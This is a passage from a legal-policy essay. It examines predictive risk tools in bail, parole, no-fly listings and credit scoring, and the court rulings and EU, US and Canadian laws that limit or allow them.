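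Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues provided figures for the objection in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used records of more than 750,000 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and whose release a judge had to decide. Under New York law, judges were to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a program on part of the data to predict failure to appear, then compared its rankings with the judges' decisions. Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the program ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

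This kind of comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who were assigned cases more or less by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since they could observe how those people behaved. They then had the program choose additional people from this group to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results. In their simulations, a court that followed the program could have cut crime, measured mainly by failures to appear, by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. They found that the program could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities.

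A cut of that size in the jail population would let thousands of people who had not been convicted stay at home, which matters to anyone who cares about the presumption of innocence. But the figures assume that judges follow the program's recommendations, and real judges often don't. Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, cites a 2016 study from Virginia in which judges imprisoned 42 per cent of the offenders for whom the risk tool favoured an alternative to prison, and did not imprison 23 per cent of those for whom it favoured prison. Judges may also interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant. Geddes describes an experiment by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Nicholas Scurich in which poverty counted in a defendant's favour when judges had no risk score, but the same risk information made them more likely to imprison poor defendants and less likely to imprison relatively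 affluent ones.

More recent evidence weakens the claim that judges predict worse than algorithms. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a pre-trial risk assessment in some cases but not in others. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the tool alone would have made them worse. The tool was a short points scale, much cruder than the New York program, so the trial does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, but it does show that courts cannot assume the tool they use will produce the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

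Risk scores may have changed the purposes of bail more than the accuracy of bail decisions. In *Smart Justice?*, Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann (2025) traced American bail reform from the 1960s, when reformers wanted to stop courts jailing people for being poor, through a period of routine preventive detention to the present reliance on risk tools. They found a shift from blame and punishment towards preventing crime. Kerr had expected roughly this change, but much of it came before the new tools, so they cannot have caused all of it.

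If a good program does beat the average judge, Kerr and Earle's complaint about thin evidence would count in favour of the program. Their complaint about presuming things of people who have done nothing would still hold, but it would apply to the judge as well. A ban on scores alone would let judges go on making the same presumption where no one could see it. To be consistent, Kerr and Earle would have to object to detention for predicted dangerousness whoever makes the prediction, as Justice Marshall did in *Salerno*, and that is a much larger demand than a rule about algorithms. The objection has less force outside the courts. Before lenders had software to do it, no official was judging borrowers' reliability from their Facebook friends, so a ban there would not mean that a person went back to making the same forecast.

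### Which facts may count against a person

Slobogin accepts that courts will make predictions and wants them to use these to reduce the number of people in prison. In his scheme, the law would set a sentencing range for each offence based on what the offender deserves. A parole board would have to release the offender at the bottom of the range unless a risk tool showed a high risk of violent crime. Slobogin argues for a presumption in favour of the tool's result because officials who are free to ignore it tend to keep low-risk people locked up. He cites an audit of prisons in three states, in which researchers estimated that about half the prisoners would go free if danger to the public were the only reason for holding them.

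This answers part of Kerr and Earle's case, because nobody would serve longer than a proven crime deserved and the forecast would mostly lead to earlier release. But the prisoner with six points on the parole agency's scale might have a range of four to seven years. If the agency's label now stands for a high risk of violent crime, he may serve three years more than a man who committed the same offence and scored two. A presumption in favour of the tool would also make it harder for him to argue for release. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, whose conditions for preventive detention Wenzelburger and colleagues quote, would require the state to judge him "as an individual, not simply as a member of a group".

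In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen explained what that phrase might reasonably demand, and she did not think it ruled out statistics. She argued that citizens are entitled to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of living under law, so they must be able to anticipate which facts officials will use to predict their behaviour, and to act so that those facts don't apply to them. She also objected to predicting from signs of entrenched disadvantage. Geddes illustrates why control matters with a concert where 99 per cent of the audience got in without paying. If a court convicts you on that figure, having bought a ticket does not protect you.

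Jorgensen's test accepts some items on the parole scale and not others, a distinction that neither of Kerr and Earle's demands makes. The points for earlier convictions pass, since people know that a conviction may count against them later and can usually avoid one by obeying the law. The point for having no job to go to is doubtful, because getting a job depends on employers and lacking one is often a sign of disadvantage. The point for an arrest before the age of 21 is also doubtful, since the police can arrest someone who has done nothing. The COMPAS question about arrests in the family clearly fails. If scores used only the factors that pass, people could again foresee some of the legal consequences of their actions, as Holmes's bad man could.

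A defender of Slobogin's scheme would be right to point out that if facts people cannot control help to predict violence, a tool without them will sort prisoners less accurately, and some harmless prisoners will stay inside who would otherwise have gone home. The test also permits more than Kerr and Earle would like, because the weight on each conviction still comes from other people's behaviour. But it does apply to judges. A judge who quietly counts a defendant's neighbourhood or his brother's record against him fails the test, as COMPAS does, and a short, published points scale limited to convictions would pass more easily than either.

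## Laws and court rulings on prediction, 2019 to 2026

### Who decides that someone may not fly

The no-fly list was Kerr and Earle's main example of prediction replacing proof, and judges in the United States and Canada have since described how officials compile such lists. In the United States, federal agencies nominate people and the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center decides whom to list. Judge Raymond Fisher (2019), writing for a federal appeals court in *Kashem v. Barr*, explained that the Center needs "reasonable suspicion" that a person poses one of four kinds of terrorist threat, such as a threat to an aircraft. The nominating agency must supply specific intelligence, not just a hunch.

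In Canada, the Secure Air Travel Act of 2015 lets the public safety minister list people on "reasonable grounds to suspect" that they will threaten transport security or fly somewhere to commit a terrorism offence. Each time a listed person tries to fly, the minister decides whether to let them board, order extra screening or keep them off the plane. Justice David Stratas (2024), in *Brar and Dulai v. Canada*, therefore thought it wrong to call the register a no-fly list.

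Neither judge mentions an algorithm when describing how names get on the list. Agencies may use software to find people to nominate, but in both countries an official makes the decision after reading a file. The essay's claim about lists that use predictive algorithms therefore still has no confirmed example.

The files in *Kashem* also differ from a risk score because the government was predicting from what it thought the plaintiffs themselves had done, rather than what similar people had done. The four plaintiffs were American citizens who had not been charged with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years, according to the ACLU (2019), which represented them. The government alleged that one had trained with weapons at a camp in Somalia and fought alongside militants, and that another had distributed a terrorist preacher's lectures and called for the bombing of Jewish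 settlements. The men disputed that they were a threat, and Fisher stressed that no court had decided whether the allegations were true. The government never had to prove them, so Kerr and Earle were right about the missing proof, even though the predictions had little to do with statistics.

### What the courts required

Before 2015, an American traveller who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the list. A trial court ruled in 2014 that this violated due process, and the government changed its procedure. If listed people ask, it now tells them that they are on the list and which of the four criteria it applied, and it may add a summary of the evidence. They can reply, the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, and a court can review that decision. Some people receive much more detail than others. One of the four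 men learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip he made to Yemen in 2010.

The plaintiffs also challenged the prediction itself. Their two expert witnesses, a sociologist who studied risk assessment in criminal justice and a forensic psychiatrist who advised the intelligence agencies, knew of no method that could reliably predict terrorism. The government replied in its *Redacted Public Brief for Appellees* (2018), under the heading "Due Process Does Not Forbid Predictive Judgments". Fisher's court held that a rule is not unconstitutionally vague merely because officials have to predict crime to apply it, and quoted the remark about prediction that the Supreme Court had repeated in *Salerno*.

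The court gave listed people more procedural protection than the government had offered. They are normally entitled to all the reasons for their listing and to the evidence for and against them. The government may withhold classified material only if it truly affects national security, and must then make up for the secrecy where it can, for example by writing a summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance. The four men still lost, because the judges had read the secret files and concluded that fuller disclosure would not have helped them, which the men had no way to check.

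The standard of evidence is harder to defend. It is reasonable suspicion, which is what police officers need to stop someone briefly in the street. Fisher admitted that the government had found no case in which so little evidence justified so serious a loss of liberty, and that a flight ban, unlike a street stop, has no end date. He accepted the standard because Congress had ordered the agency to stop people who "may be" a threat. The plaintiffs pointed out that officials can therefore list someone they think is probably harmless. In *Salerno*, the government had needed a criminal charge and clear and convincing evidence of danger to jail someone. Jail is much worse than a flight ban, which partly explains the difference, but the trial court had found that the ban separated people from their spouses and children for long periods and caused some of them to lose jobs and medical care.

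The Canadian cases had similar outcomes. Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai brought the first appeals under the Secure Air Travel Act (Federal Court, 2022). Justice Noël (2022) upheld Brar's listing in *Brar v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)*, and the court upheld Dulai's too. It found that the Act restricted Dulai's Charter right to move within and leave Canada, but that the restriction was justified. It also found that both men had lost some security of the person, though through a fair process. Because much of the evidence was secret, the court had appointed two lawyers to argue for Brar and Dulai in hearings that the men could not attend.

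In June 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the men's further appeals. Stratas doubted that the Act had infringed their rights, but assumed that it had and found the safeguards more than adequate. The minister need only think it possible, rather than probable, that a person will fly to commit an offence. Somebody who openly supports a terrorist act and has the means and motive to carry it out might meet that test. Kerr and Earle had used "preemption" as a criticism, but Stratas described the Act as working "preventatively, proactively and pre-emptively" and treated this as a reason for judges to give Parliament some leeway.

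The Act does require one safeguard that suits predictions particularly well, a review of each listing by the minister every 90 days. This resembles the expiry dates that Matsumi and Solove want for forecasts, except that the minister can renew a listing indefinitely. The court can also consider evidence that has emerged since the listing. That is sensible if the question is whether someone is dangerous now, and the new evidence may clear them, but a listed person may also have to answer a case that has changed since they first objected.

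### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The courts in these cases approved or improved a right to contest predictions but did not restrict the predictions themselves. The European Union went further in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, by setting the kind of limit on prediction that Kerr and Earle asked for. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits companies and authorities from selling or using AI systems to assess a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The ban applies even if the system is accurate and its user offers explanations or hearings.

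The legislators gave a similar reason. In Recital 42, part of the Act's preamble, they wrote that in line with the presumption of innocence, people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", not on what an AI system predicts from facts such as their nationality, debts, number of children or type of car. The recital extends the presumption to people nobody has accused of anything, as Kerr and Earle had done, though there is no sign that the legislators took the idea from them. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the article itself prohibits much less than the recital suggests.

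One reason is the exception at the end of the article. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that activity. In February 2025 the Commission published examples in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*:

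| Use of AI | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Banned |
| Tax officials look for likely criminals using profiles that include dual nationality and number of children | Normally banned |
| Police rate children's risk of offending partly by the ratings of their siblings, friends and parents | Probably banned |
| Police forecast burglaries by district | Not banned: no individual assessed |
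| A judge deciding on pre-trial detention consults a tool that uses age group, income and employment | Not banned: supports the judge's assessment |
| A tool helps officials decide on a prisoner's early release | Not banned: supports an assessment of past offences and conduct |

The exception makes sense for an investigation. In another of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they have tried to buy guns in online chat groups, and software then helps to track their cars. The exception fits early release much less well. A court has already settled whether the prisoner was involved in a crime, and the parole board wants to know whether he will commit another.

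The Commission has a second way to reach its result, through the word "solely". If officials consider something besides the profile, the prediction no longer rests on the profile alone. The Commission saw that this could empty the ban of meaning, and so required the additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Even so, the parole board from the earlier example would have no trouble complying. It could read the prisoner's convictions and conduct reports, treat his six points as support for its own judgment, and refuse to release him. (If the board adds up the points by hand, the Act may not apply at all, since it covers only AI systems.)

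The Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as narrow, with a high threshold. Critics who say that "solely" leaves most tools lawful have a strong case in courts and prisons, where almost everyone has a charge or conviction that can serve as the objective fact. The ban may therefore change little before trial. If a defendant is accused of a serious offence, the judge may consult a tool that counts his income and unemployment against him. Justice Marshall objected in *Salerno* that the government was treating the charge as evidence of danger, and here the charge also allows the judge to use a profile.

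The criticism is less convincing for people with no criminal case against them. Police who rate a boy as a future offender because of his brother have no objective fact to point to, and the ban appears to stop them. The idea that people should not have to answer for crimes they have not committed is also strongest here. But even here the ban has considerable gaps. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, so a government could build a fully automated no-fly list without breaching it. The ban also does not cover predictions of minor administrative offences or most checks that companies run to protect their own business. Nor does it cover an officer who guesses from someone's nationality and car without using software, though he may break other laws.

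Tools not covered by the ban fall into the Act's high-risk class if police or other criminal justice authorities use them to predict offending. The rules for that class include oversight by trained people who understand the system's limits and can stop using it. The Dutch probation service's use of an algorithm called OxRec shows why such rules matter. The service used it about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The European Commission cited OxRec in a footnote to a passage on how crime prediction could help authorities short of resources. According to FPF, an investigation then found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broken privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. As in *Ewert*, the objection was to the tool's flaws, so an improved version could return.

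The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. Early in 2026, FPF reported that no regulator had announced any action under any of the Act's bans. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A court could therefore still read "solely" more strictly. By September 2026, the compliance guide *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* listed two new bans in Article 5, on sexual images of people who have not consented and on child abuse material, but its entry on crime prediction still depended on the word "solely".

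### Explaining a credit score

European law has done more for the right to contest, mainly through disputes about credit. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, a lender turned down a German woman after the agency supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret, as the company behind COMPAS had done in *Loomis*. SCHUFA also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

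The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but argued that it was not the decision-maker. This argument would have left the loan applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

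The ruling matters because of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which bars institutions from making decisions about people solely by automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU called this a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their own view and challenge the decision. The article therefore limits prediction by default, but gives people only a right to contest once an exception applies. Since a lender can ask for consent on the application form, most borrowers are likely to have only the right to contest.

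The CJEU explained in 2025 what a person must be told to be able to challenge an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. It might be better to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

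If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake. In 2014, Crawford and Schultz had proposed a neutral arbiter for much the same purpose. With this right, Loomis could have asked a court to examine how COMPAS weighted his answers.

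A good explanation can reveal an outdated address or somebody else's debt, but a customer whose data are correct needs a rule about which facts a lender may use. Europe has such rules, including one that covers the essay's example of lenders who look at applicants' Facebook friends. The European Commission notes that the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive forbids lenders to take information from social networks when they assess whether a consumer can repay. They must rely on relevant financial facts such as income and expenses. German law also forbids companies to base a score on address data alone. The AI Act bans social scoring, which it defines as AI scores that lead to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Ordinary credit scoring from relevant financial data remains lawful. Unlike the ban on crime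 prediction, these rules let lenders forecast but restrict the data they may use. They are also easier to check, since a regulator can look at a list of inputs.

### Canada after the federal AI bill

Canada, where Kerr and Earle wrote, has less law on prediction. Kate Robertson, Cynthia Khoo and Yolanda Song described early police projects in *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), a report from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Vancouver police were using a program to forecast where break-ins were likely. In Saskatoon, police were working with the province and the local university on models to identify young people at risk of going missing, with plans to move on to other problems, including repeat and violent offenders. Robertson, Khoo and Song called for a moratorium on police algorithms that learn from historical police records.

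The EU's ban would not have stopped either project as it stood in 2020, because the Vancouver program assessed places and the other project concerned missing people, and going missing is not a crime. It is harder to say whether the ban would have stopped the planned work on violent offenders. Under the Commission's reading, that would probably have depended on whether the people it scored already had criminal records.

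Canada's main rules on automated decisions concern procedure. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, binds federal departments. Before a department uses a system to make or help make decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels based on its likely effects. It must tell people that it is using the system, explain the decision and tell them how to challenge it. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department cannot avoid it by having somebody approve the system's score. But it does not prohibit any kind of prediction, and it does not bind city police forces or private companies.

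The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill the Canadian government introduced in 2022, would have required businesses to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Its failure had a limited effect on criminal justice, because the Act was aimed at commerce and would have exempted federal institutions. People who object to a prediction by the police still have to rely on the Charter and privacy statutes, and federal prisoners can also invoke the duty that the Supreme Court recognised in *Ewert*.

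Since September 2023, businesses and public bodies in Quebec have had to tell people when a decision about them is made exclusively by automated means. On request, they must explain the reasons and main factors behind the decision. They must also give people a chance to put their case to somebody who can review it. As in Europe, these rights don't apply if an employee takes a real part in the decision.
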